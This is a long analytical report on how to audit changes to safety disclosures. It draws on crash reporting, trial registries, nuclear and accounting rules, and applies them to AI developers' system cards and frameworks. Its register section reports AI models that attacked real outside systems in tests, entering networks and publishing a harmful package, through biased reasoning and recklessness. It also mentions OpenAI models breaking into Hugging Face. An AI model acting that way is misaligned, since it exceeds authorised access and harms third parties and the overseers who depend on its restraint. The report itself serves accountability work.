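Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes the reports as spreadsheets, and its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines every field.

A crash report keeps the same Report ID in every version. When the company updates the report, NHTSA's portal assigns the next version number and records the submission date, so the company cannot choose either. A separate Same Incident ID links reports that different companies file about the same crash. A carmaker and a software supplier might describe one collision differently, and a reader can use this ID to compare their accounts.

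Another group of fields records when the company received notice of the crash and whether it first heard from a complaint, data sent by the vehicle, the police, its own staff, testing, the media or some other source. No AI incident form described so far has fields this specific. They cover who first reported the crash, not who found an error in an earlier version, so a register for corrections would need to record the source again at every update. The public files give only the month and year, which is too coarse for checking a deadline of one or five days.

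NHTSA keeps a public change log for the data, which is worth reading before drawing conclusions from it. In July 2023 the agency merged the report types "Monthly Update" and "Other Update" into "Update", so a chart of monthly updates would fall to zero then even if companies had kept reporting as before. The same release renamed "Highest Injury Severity" to "Highest Injury Severity Alleged", which changes how a reader should understand the entries.

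The regulator itself causes some changes in the record. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, cut off several crash narratives because of faulty characters in the text, and the July release restored them. The robotaxi company Zoox submitted a report on 14 February 2023, but a system fault kept it out of the March release, so someone comparing only the public files could have accused Zoox of filing late. An auditor should therefore record who made each change, even when it was the regulator.

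### Histories of clinical trials

Medical researchers register a trial before it starts and state its primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. This is meant to stop them from measuring many things and then presenting the one that came out best. Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2014) explain in *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* that the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov documents any later change to the primary outcome.

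The study *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* tested how much these histories add by retrieving every historical version of the registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 23% of the trials, the investigators had changed the primary outcome after the trial began, and in 8% the change was major.

Published results were also compared with the registry for 292 trials. In 41%, the publication differed from the latest registry entry, which an ordinary check would catch. In another 14%, or about 40 trials, the publication matched the latest entry, but an earlier entry had given a different outcome. The trial researchers had changed the registry first and then published to match, so anyone who compared only the final entry with the article would have found nothing wrong. Most of these hidden changes were minor, but 4%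 of the trials had a major one.

A registry history shows a change but often not the reason for it. In a sample of early COVID-19 trials, *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changed primary outcomes in 19 of 87 registry entries, and the publications justified only eight of the changes. The researchers behind the other 11 may have had good reasons, since the early pandemic disrupted many plans, but readers had no way to know.

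The German result applies to a frontier developer that weakens its safety framework shortly before releasing a model. The system card would match the current framework, and only the framework's history would show the change.

### What AI disclosures lack

AI developers mostly publish on their own websites, where they control the text and its history. No public registry assigns version numbers. Some developers, including Anthropic in its system cards, keep changelogs, but the practice varies between companies and between documents from the same company.

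*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers compared the versions and found that both companies had weakened some commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification.

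In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to something it "may" do. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version kept the threshold but dropped the example and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body is responsible.

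Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. They object that readers cannot tell which of these happened, because the companies published no changelog with reasons. They contrast this with Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026. That was arguably a larger retreat than any of the edits by xAI or Google DeepMind, but Anthropic published a long explanation with it. In a register, the reason column for that change would be filled in, and an auditor could test the reason.

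Outside services have begun to fill the gap by saving copies of developers' pages and hashing them. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 system card on 23 April 2026 and updated it the next day. The only notice of the change was one sentence saying that OpenAI had added information about safeguards for the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. ConductAtlas, a commercial monitoring service, recorded that sentence in *Post-Publication API Safeguard Update*, but it only began tracking the page on 9 July. Readers can use its hash to check whether the text has changed since then, but not to find out what the card contained on 23 April.

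ConductAtlas (2026) compared hashed copies of the page from 2 and 4 September and flagged another change. It rated the change as low in severity, but even that was too high. OpenAI's website had added a new post to the top of the three "keep reading" links at the foot of the page and dropped the oldest, and the page's title was a few words shorter.

The service also summarized this trivial change incorrectly, writing that OpenAI had removed a link to its post about the Hugging Face incident. The before-and-after text on the same ConductAtlas page shows that the link had only moved down one place. An auditor who copied the summary into a register would have recorded a removal that never happened, which would look like an attempt to hide bad news.

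The September copies also cover only the web page that introduces the system card. The card opens separately, so OpenAI could have edited it without changing either hash. To avoid both problems, an auditor should hash the document itself, keep a second hash of the main text without menus and links, and read the changed words before describing them.

### A register for Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) revised most of the important claims in the July post. The register below omits hashes and full quotations to save space.

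| Claim | 30 July | 9 September | Finder | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, in six test runs | Four, in seven test runs | Anthropic, in August, while assembling transcripts for METR | The first search missed a set of transcripts |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 | As above | As above |
| Amount searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts | Anthropic | It widened the search after finding the fourth incident |
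| Why the tests were online | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration | No change | None needed |
| Why the models attacked real systems | They believed the systems were simulated; "closer to a harness and operational failure" | Biased reasoning and recklessness as well | Anthropic | The July analysis relied on the models' own stated beliefs |
| Whether the newest model stopped by itself | Yes, and this was grounds for cautious optimism | Yes, but perhaps by luck | Anthropic | It usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode |
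| Outside organisations informed | Two of three reached | All | Gap filled | Anthropic was still trying to reach the third in July |
| Time the harmful package stayed online | Roughly one hour | About 90 minutes; corrected on 10 September to under an hour | Not stated | Anthropic "misstated" the detail |
| Neighbouring systems one model entered | No figure | Several; corrected on 10 September to one | Not stated | As above |

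Anthropic attributes the missed transcripts to the volume of material and its wish to disclose quickly. In July it had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant files. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* gives the same account. For the second search, Anthropic scanned everything for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged, about 2% of the total.

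The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic published only a week after beginning its review on 23 July, and the post promised updates if any details changed. But the explanation accounts for the missed files better than the change in wording. In July Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those where Claude "could have" reached the internet, and in September as those where "we believed" Claude could have done so. If the July post had said "we believed", the September version would have resolved an uncertainty Anthropic had already disclosed, but instead it corrects a claim Anthropic had made with too much confidence.

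The fourth incident counts as self-found because no outsider had raised it. But Anthropic found it while preparing evidence for an outside investigator, and might not have looked again otherwise. The finder column should include both facts.

The stated cause needs two rows because Anthropic changed only part of it. Anthropic still attributes the internet access to a configuration error in an environment built by its testing partner, Irregular, but it has changed its explanation of why the models went ahead. It now thinks they read the evidence selectively to justify continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and pressed on with the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. Summarising the change as "from operational failure to misalignment" would leave out the configuration error, which is still part of Anthropic's explanation.

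Anthropic also changed the kind of evidence it used. The July explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, altered the clues they saw and examined their internal activity. It admitted that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong. The re-runs are better evidence than the models' written reasoning, although Anthropic describes its findings from the models' internal activity as weak.

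The row about the newest model is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic openly revisited its July explanation of the cause, but noted in a bracketed aside that the newest model's decision to stop may have been luck. In July, the company had cited that decision as one of four reasons for optimism. A text comparison would not flag the change, because it appears in a different document and different words.

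The total of four incidents also needs a note explaining what it counts. In July Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The wider search found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones. An auditor should ask how many milder cases there were and how Anthropic decided which cases were severe enough to count.

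The corrections to the two pages differ in quality. In the 3 August notice on the July post, Anthropic reports that it corrected the name of the test in which OpenAI's Hugging Face incident occurred, but gives neither the old name nor the new one. The 10 September notice is much better because it puts each old claim next to its replacement. It also shows that a later version can be less accurate than an earlier one. The July figure of roughly one hour for the package was close to right, the September figure of 90 minutes was wrong, and the correction returned to a figure near the original. Muncaster (2026) quoted the new assessment at length in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* on the morning of 10 September, so auditors have a dated outside record of parts of it.

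METR is now investigating all four incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal systems. On 23 October, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published assessments of another incident, from July, in which a Claude model attacked an outside software project during one of the institute's tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack failed.

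Anthropic had stated in September that its four incidents did not include this one. Under the NRC's rule it would get its own report number, and the register should likewise give it its own record. Adding it to the row for the number of incidents would make it look as if Anthropic had corrected its count from four to five, when the company had reported on a separate event. The January incident was also a new event, which the NRC would number separately, but it showed that the July count was incomplete, so it belongs both in its own record and in the row for the count.

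### Common failures

Overwritten pages, such as OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, cause the most damage because the auditor may never learn that an earlier version existed. A nuclear operator in Japan similarly overwrote borehole records. A monitoring service that starts after the first edit, as ConductAtlas did with the GPT-5.5 card, cannot recover the original version. The auditor should set up automatic captures of a developer's main safety pages before any incident, and take them more than once a day around a product launch.

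A changed denominator can make a record look better when the facts have become worse. Anthropic's figures work out at one incident for every 47,000 runs searched in July and one for every 120 million transcripts in September. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, although the number of incidents had risen. The two rates are not comparable because the July total consisted of hacking tests that Anthropic thought could reach the internet, while the September total included non-security tests, training environments and logs from subordinate agents. Anthropic did not publish either rate, but a journalist or a company lawyer easily could. The auditor should calculate a rate only for the group that was actually exposed, in this case hacking tests with a route to the internet, including the set that the first search missed.

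A retelling can also change what is being counted. Anthropic reported that 15 systems had installed the harmful package, but SecurityWeek reported 15 third parties. One organisation may own several systems, so the number of organisations could be lower. Register entries should come from the developer's own text wherever it exists, with news reports as evidence of dates.

When categories are renamed, their labels no longer match between versions. In July Anthropic numbered its incidents 1 to 3, and in September it lettered them A to D in a different order. The July post's Incident 1 became Incident B, and Incident 2 became Incident A. Anyone who matched the first incident in one document to the first in the other would conclude that Anthropic had changed the model, the target and the harm. Muncaster quotes a passage from the September text that refers to "incident 3", so both systems were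 in use at once. An auditor can solve this by giving each claim a permanent number, as NHTSA's Same Incident ID does for crashes.

The last common failure is publishing an update without correcting the old claim. When Anthropic published its new assessment on 9 September, the July post still gave three incidents, an earliest date in April and the operational explanation. Its only update notice was from 3 August, although Anthropic had promised to update the post if details changed. A reader who found the post through a search engine would have seen no warning that the company no longer stood by its main conclusion.

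The same thing happens within single documents, even when the authors are careful. Stelling and colleagues' study now discusses events of February 2026, so they have evidently revised it since December. It scores G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, at 38% for risk governance in the results but 42% in the discussion. OpenAI's score is 35% in one place and 39% in the other, and the scores for Microsoft and xAI have similar mismatches. The most likely cause is that the researchers rescored the frameworks and missed some passages. After every correction, the auditor should search the whole record for the old figure, including summaries, tables and image captions, and list each place where it still appears.

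## Judging whether a change matters and whether correcting it earns credit

A claim register for a long system card may hold hundreds of changes, most of them as trivial as the footnote capitalization in Anthropic's changelog. The auditor has to pick out those that could have affected a regulator's decision and judge whether the developer deserves credit for making them. American nuclear regulation has a test for each judgment. Accountants have worked on the related problem of how to treat errors too small to matter individually.

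### The nuclear accuracy rule

NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires everything a reactor owner or licence applicant gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard covers records that the law requires the company to keep, even if it never submits them. Under the second paragraph, a company that identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety or for the common defence must tell the NRC's regional office within two working days, unless another rule already requires a report.

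A company can break the first paragraph by honest mistake, because the wording doesn't require knowledge or intent. It breaks the second only if it fails to report something it has itself identified as significant. This leaves a gap, because a company that never analyses a worrying result hasn't identified it as significant. eCFR's *§ 52.6 Completeness and accuracy of information* repeats both paragraphs almost word for word for newer kinds of licence, such as early site permits, and has the same gap.

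Unlike the state laws on frontier developers, the rule covers every material fact in a submission, but it does not apply to press releases, which those laws can cover.

### The North Anna decisions

The NRC settled what "material" means about a decade before it wrote this rule, in a dispute over a geological fault. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build four reactors at North Anna in Virginia. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), a licensing board found that the company made 12 false statements to the agency between 1968 and 1973. It imposed $60,000 in fines, part of the heaviest penalties in its 13-year history. In 1976 the NRC's commissioners upheld seven charges, cleared the company of 12 others and set the penalty at $32,500. The Fourth Circuit's *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*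 (1978), a federal appeals court ruling, upheld that decision against challenges from the company and a local environmental group.

All sides agreed that VEPCO believed its statements when it made them. The commissioners held that this was no defence, because the ban on material false statements exists to give the agency the "true and full information" it needs to do its job. For the same reason, they held that silence on a matter of major importance to a licensing decision can count as a false statement. Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), describes the company's offence as failing to inform the NRC of the faulting. On this reading, TEPCO's use of "core damage" at Fukushima would probably have been a false statement too.

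Information was material if a reasonable member of the agency's staff should consider it in doing his job, whether or not it would have changed the agency's decision. The seven statements were material even though the agency's appeal board had found, in a separate proceeding, that the North Anna site was stable and that the fault didn't rule out building there. A frontier developer therefore can't rebut a finding of materiality by showing that the regulator would have reached the same decision anyway.

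The commissioners excused two charges concerning an opinion that a consultant sincerely held and had based on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. The court warned that this was not a general exemption, and that nothing in the record protected an opinion its author did not hold or a false statement disguised as an opinion. This matters for AI because many of the most important sentences in a system card are judgements, such as that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. For each judgement, the auditor should ask who held it and what they had examined.

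VEPCO's honest belief did help justify a small penalty. The environmental group argued that $32,500 was so low that it was an abuse of discretion, but the court disagreed because the company had not meant to deceive. Honesty counts for more under SB 53, where a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. The NRC has also softened its language since 1976. It now reserves "material false statement" for egregious cases, so a company in VEPCO's position today would more likely receive a citation for inaccurate information.

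### Small errors that add up

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, publish bulletins describing how they apply the law to errors in company accounts. The bulletins are not binding rules. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999) starts with a company whose misstatements together overstate its net income by 4%. Whether the overstatement is material depends on all the relevant facts, qualitative as well as quantitative, so it can't be judged by the percentage alone.

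The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), or SAB 108, deals with errors that build up over time. In its main example, a company records $20 too much expense a year for five years, leaving a liability on its balance sheet $100 too high. The company has judged each year's error immaterial. In the fifth year it again measures the error as $20.

Suppose a company's balance sheet error grows by $20 a year for five years, and an error of $50 would matter to its investors. The "rollover" method counts only the error that arises in the current year's income, so it gives $20 each year and never reaches $50. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole error in the balance sheet at the end of the year, whenever it arose, so it passes $50 in the third year, at $60, and reaches $100 in the fifth. SEC staff had seen companies let an error grow this way until removing it would have distorted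 a year's results, and then conclude that it should stay on the books permanently.

The cumulative error can be smaller than the error in a single year's results. In the bulletin's second example, a company books $110 of this year's revenue in the previous year, and then $50 of next year's revenue in this one. At the end of this year its balance sheet is wrong by $50. Its revenue for the year is $60 too low, because it leaves out the $110 and includes $50 that belongs to next year. The staff therefore want companies to measure every error both ways and to adjust the accounts if either result is material.

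Accountants set a slightly higher threshold for materiality than the NRC did in 1976. They ask whether the error would *probably* have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report, while the NRC asks only whether a reasonable official should have considered the information. The NRC's test suits safety disclosures better because a regulator reads them largely to decide what to look into.

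### Restatements, revisions and non-reliance notices

A company that finds an accumulated error must decide in which year to record the correction. If the company in the main example removes the full $100 in year five, it fixes that year's $20 error but also understates that year's expenses by the $80 that built up earlier. If $80 is material, the company has to correct the earlier years instead, even though the error in each of them was and remains immaterial. Compliance Week reported that companies often puzzled over errors that are material in total but not in any one period.

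How publicly a company corrects errors in its old accounts depends on whether those accounts were materially wrong by themselves. If they were, the company must restate them (a "Big R" restatement). If they were not, it can change the old figures the next time it prints them, without amending any report it has already filed (a "little r" revision). Someone who still has the old report gets no warning of a revision. The company itself makes the first judgement of materiality, and it has some reason to prefer the quieter revision.

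If a company decides that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has issued, it must announce this on the SEC's Form 8-K, generally within four business days. The company identifies the accounts and briefly describes what is wrong, and it can file before it has worked out the correct figures.

AI developers have no equivalent notice, though one would be useful. A line at the top of Anthropic's July post on its security incidents would have warned readers while the company prepared its new assessment. Such a notice makes it easier to choose between speed and accuracy, because a developer usually knows that an old claim is wrong well before it knows what should replace it.

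### Counting changes in wording

Most safety claims are not numbers, but an auditor can still compare each new version with both the previous version and the first. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that outside experts will test every new model before release. The second version limits the promise to frontier models, and the third adds "where practicable". In the fourth, the company "may" arrange outside tests. Each edit is modest compared with the previous version, but comparing the fourth version with the first shows that the company no longer promises any outside testing.

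The auditor should compare the current wording in each row of the register with the previous version, which is the equivalent of the rollover method, and with the baseline filing, which is the equivalent of the iron curtain method. Comparing only with the baseline would miss edits that the developer later undid, such as those to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement. The iron curtain method likewise misses errors that a company has already reversed, because they no longer show in the closing balance.

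It also helps to consider changes to different claims about the same subject together. Anthropic's September revisions changed the reported number, dates and causes of the incidents, as well as the grounds for optimism. A regulator might reasonably have let any one of these changes pass. Together, they shift the account from faulty test set-ups to models that sometimes ignored signs they were attacking real systems. Most regulators would want to look further into that.

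The analogy with accounting fails in several ways. Dollar amounts can be added together, but a "may" and an extra incident have no common unit. Errors in accounts can also cancel out, as the $110 and the $50 partly did, whereas overstating the risk from one model doesn't make up for understating the risk from another. Finally, an old figure in a set of accounts was wrong, but an old promise may have been sound when the developer made it, so a large distance from the baseline shows how far the developer has moved and isn't evidence of fault.

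Financial accounts carry every uncorrected error forward, because one year's closing balance is the next year's opening balance. But a claim about an AI model can stop mattering when the developer withdraws the model, so the auditor has to check whether anyone still relies on the claim before counting changes to it.

The remaining question is whether an official who had relied on the baseline would want to look again after reading the current version. This applies the North Anna test to the whole series of changes, without a numerical threshold. Competent auditors may reach different answers, so each should write down which changes they combined and why.

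### How the NRC credits corrections

The NRC decides how to respond to inaccurate information under its Enforcement Policy. The commissioners approved revisions to the policy on 18 November 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*), and the changes took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). None of the changes listed in the NRC's formal notice concerns corrected information. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the agency's chairman, Wright, voted for a text whose passage on corrected information matches the August 2025 version in substance. A presidential order on reforming the agency may lead to more changes, but the staff need the commissioners' approval to make them.

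| Situation | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| The company promptly finds and corrects its error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it | No action over the original error |
| The error comes to light after the NRC has relied on the information or questioned it | Some action, even if the company corrects it |
| The statement was accurate at first, but new information or better technology has shown it to be wrong | No citation, if the company corrected it when the new information became available |
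| The company recognises that uncorrected information is significant and leaves it uncorrected | Possibly a separate citation for the silence |
| The failure to correct casts doubt on the company's basic trustworthiness | Possibly an order changing, suspending or revoking its licence |

The NRC also considers how easy the error was to detect, and treats an innocent error more severely if the company had clear opportunities to notice it. The third row is close to the accountants' distinction between an error and a change of estimate. Both protect someone who used the available facts properly and later learned more, but the NRC also requires the company to then correct the old statement.

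If the agency does act, it grades the violation partly by what it would have done with the right information.

| What the NRC would probably have done | Deliberate or careless | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a suspension or other immediate action | Level I (most serious) | Level II |
| Reconsidered its position or made substantial further inquiries | Level II | Level III |

Level IV covers lesser cases, such as a missing report that would only have widened the next routine inspection. This grading is consistent with North Anna, under which a statement can be material even if it would have changed nothing. The likely effect on the agency's decision determines how serious the violation is.

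The 2026 revision made one change that matters for slow corrections. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) notes that it clarified the credit a company gets for finding a violation and fixing it promptly and thoroughly. Under the August 2025 policy, if the NRC found the problem, it timed the company's response from the day it told the company. Under the text that Wright approved, the NRC normally times the response from when the company first became aware of the problem, no matter who found it, so a company that already knew can no longer gain time by waiting for the inspector.

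A fix must also be comprehensive, which depends partly on whether the company addressed the general area of concern or only the specific violation. If the response is too slow or too narrow, the company will always face at least the standard fine when the agency is considering a penalty. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records that the NRC updated its staff manual in July to match the revised policy.

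Anthropic's change from three incidents to four would do fairly well by these standards, because the company found the fourth itself, published it the following month and widened its search. However, its July claim was overconfident, and it was assembling evidence for METR when it found the fourth incident. An auditor therefore has to decide when an outside request should remove a developer's credit for finding an error. A general request for transcripts probably shouldn't, but a pointed question about whether the search had missed any incidents should.

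The NRC relies on a submission when it grants a licence, but no American agency licenses frontier models, so it is harder to say when an AI regulator has relied on a claim. For most claims the nearest equivalent is the model's release, when customers start to depend on the system card. Sometimes a regulator's decision provides a better date. California's emergency office, for example, concluded by 10 August 2026 that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was not reportable, presumably relying on what OpenAI had disclosed by then. The NRC may reopen a closed enforcement case if someone gave it incomplete or inaccurate information that would have been material to the outcome. A state regulator could do the same with decisions that an event falls below the reporting threshold.

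Developers also give regulators information in meetings and calls. The NRC rarely punishes an error in an unsworn oral statement unless the speaker was at least careless or the information was significant. But if the company has a transcript or summary of the meeting that contains the error and doesn't correct it promptly, the agency may act even though the original mistake was innocent. Any regulator can adopt this approach with little effort by sending the developer a written note of each conversation and asking for corrections.

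### Whether penalties discourage candour

The table of responses partly answers the objection that the NRC's approach will lead companies to disclose less because they fear punishment for mistakes. A company that discovers its own error normally faces no penalty if it corrects the error promptly, but staying silent can bring a separate citation. Even after an inspector has asked about the error, the company is better off correcting it, because leaving it uncorrected can make the original violation more serious.

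That reply works only for a company that has already made a statement. Before then, a company may be safest disclosing little and keeping it vague. Reactor owners can't easily do this, because their disclosures must be complete as well as accurate and they must report anything significant within two days. Frontier developers can, because the state laws let them file a first report with little detail and never amend it. If a state copied the NRC's penalties without its duty of completeness, it would probably get shorter reports with fewer errors, which would make it harder to learn from incidents. A state should therefore require follow-up reports before it adopts those penalties.

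Critics could also object that the policy is too lenient. A developer might release bad news in instalments, each just before a question would have exposed it, and claim credit each time for coming forward. On paper, the policy prevents this because credit depends on how quickly the developer acted after it knew. An instalment held back for six weeks would not count as prompt, even if nobody had asked about it.

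A regulator could go further and treat its first question about an incident as covering the whole incident, so that anything the company disclosed later would come too late for full credit. This would be hard on an honest developer whose investigation took six weeks, so the regulator would still have to excuse facts that were new to the company. It would need dated evidence from inside the company to distinguish those facts from ones the company had held back. Without that evidence, the policy probably rewards a company that carefully discloses what it already knows a little at a time.

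### OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, objected that OpenAI seemed to be missing safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity also required these safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) set out the arguments on both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's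 claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

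Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

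An auditor can tell that the change is material without deciding who is right. The safeguards were compulsory for this model on one reading but not on the other, so any official checking compliance would need to know about the autonomy condition.

If the condition had always applied, as OpenAI says, the framework failed to state clearly something that determined whether a major safeguard was necessary. Under the NRC's standard, the framework would be incomplete, and OpenAI's good intentions would affect only the penalty. Under SB 53, good intentions could excuse the company entirely if its reading was reasonable.

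To tell a clarification from a changed commitment, the auditor should first read the framework as it stood the day before the release, without the system card. A clarification picks one of the meanings the old text already allowed. If a careful reader could not have found the autonomy condition in that text, OpenAI added it, whatever it intended. Calvin's comment is some evidence that the condition was new, although he works for an advocacy group and OpenAI reads the text differently.

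Internal documents would be better evidence. If the condition appears in drafts of the framework, training materials or Safety Advisory Group minutes from before anyone was considering GPT-5.3-Codex for release, OpenAI was probably explaining what it had always meant. If the condition first appears when staff realised the model would be rated High, it looks like a new rule for that launch. The auditor should also check whether OpenAI had ever applied the stricter reading when doing so was inconvenient.

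The timing partly favours OpenAI. It published the condition in the system card when it released the model, so it did not invent the condition to answer the Midas Project's complaint. By the NRC's test, it corrected the wording before anyone asked. But it did so on the day customers began to rely on the framework's protections for this model. An earlier notice would have let outsiders object while OpenAI could still add the safeguards.

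A developer that finds its framework ambiguous should rewrite it, whatever the internal documents show. People who look up OpenAI's commitments will read the framework and may never open the system card for one coding model. If the new text materially changes the commitment, SB 53's 30-day publication rule applies. OpenAI now knows that readers misunderstand the ambiguous sentence, so leaving it in place would be hard to defend a second time.

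The claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy needs its own row in the register. It is an expert judgement based on proxy tests, much like the consultant's opinion at North Anna. It could be wrong without discrediting OpenAI, as long as the experts believed it and had investigated properly. The earlier model's benchmark results are a good reason to ask how they investigated.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. The auditor can use this to further test the February explanation. If OpenAI really understood its framework to depend on long-range autonomy, it should have assessed the models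 involved in July for long-range autonomy before using them widely inside the company, and it should hold dated records of the result.

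## Establishing what the developer knew at each filing

Whether a false statement was an honest mistake depends on what the people behind it knew when they made it. SB 53's good-faith exception and the NRC's grading of violations both depend partly on whether the mistake was honest. Published versions of a filing rarely show what those people knew, so the auditor needs the company's internal records, such as emails, test logs, drafts, meeting minutes and sign-off sheets.

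### Building a timeline of knowledge

The auditor collects every internal record that bears on the material claims in the register and places each one on a timeline with its date, author and recipients. The auditor then marks the date of each filing and judges that filing only by records that already existed, so a test result from 20 October is not evidence of what anyone knew when a filing was made on 17 October.

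Someone in a company may know a fact that the person who signed the filing doesn't. The auditor should therefore note who knew the fact, whether the signatory did, and how easily the signatory could have found out. A signatory who received an email stating the fact could have known it, and probably did if they replied.

Drafts are often the best evidence of what the developer knew. If a draft contained a warning that the final version lacks, someone had considered it, and the auditor can ask who removed it and why. Notes made at the time are usually more reliable than interviews held years later, when everyone knows how things turned out.

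| State of mind | Meaning | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody at the company knew the fact, and a reasonable check would not have found it | No record of the fact before the filing; staff found it through later work |
| Carelessness | Someone knew it, or it was easy to find, but the signatory did not check | Contrary reports in the files; no sign that the signatory read them |
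| Deliberate ignorance | The signatory strongly suspected the statement was false and avoided confirming it | Repeated warnings to the signatory, who then skipped an easy check |
| Concealment | The signatory knew the fact and misstated it or left it out | Replies to warnings; deleted qualifications; selective use of evidence |

The company's behavior can also help show whether it believed a false statement, because people usually base their plans on what they believe, even when they hide it from others.

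### FirstEnergy's letters about the Davis-Besse reactor

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. The plant's cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks out. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through the head, or lid, of the reactor vessel. Staff could inspect them only by pushing a camera through small openings around the base of the head, and boric acid left by leaks blocked part of the view.

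In 2001 a similar plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. On 3 August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which required operators of this type of reactor to describe their recent inspections and anything that had obstructed them. The NRC wanted high-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by 31 December. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, due in late March 2002. A January shutdown would have lasted 45 days instead of 34 and cost more, mainly because of the price of replacement power, according to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006).

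Between 4 September and 1 November FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that it was safe to wait. Investigators later compared the letters with the plant's records. The table draws on the agreement, the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), and a federal appeals court opinion attached to *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice* (2010).

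| Letter, 2001 | What FirstEnergy told the NRC | What its own records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | The narrow gap above the head did not impede inspection; it described no other obstruction | In 1996 an engineer reported that staff could inspect only 50 to 60% of the head; deposits blocked the view in 1998 and 2000 |
| 17 October | Staff had inspected the entire head in 1996 | The 1996 report, and a video showing the restricted view |
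| 30 October, first letter | Staff had cleaned the head in 2000 to allow a good inspection in 2002 | The engineer in charge knew that substantial deposits remained, and a consultant had described them in September 2001 |
| 30 October, second letter | Its photographs were "representative" of the head | The inspection videos showed much larger deposits |
| 1 November | A risk assessment assumed that staff had inspected all but four nozzles in 1996 | The 1996 report, whose author had assured the risk analyst that the assumption was correct |

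FirstEnergy worded some of its statements carefully. In the first letter, it wrote that staff had inspected the part of the head "accessible through the weep holes", the small openings at the base. This was true and implied that the inspection was limited, but the NRC had asked the company to describe the limits.

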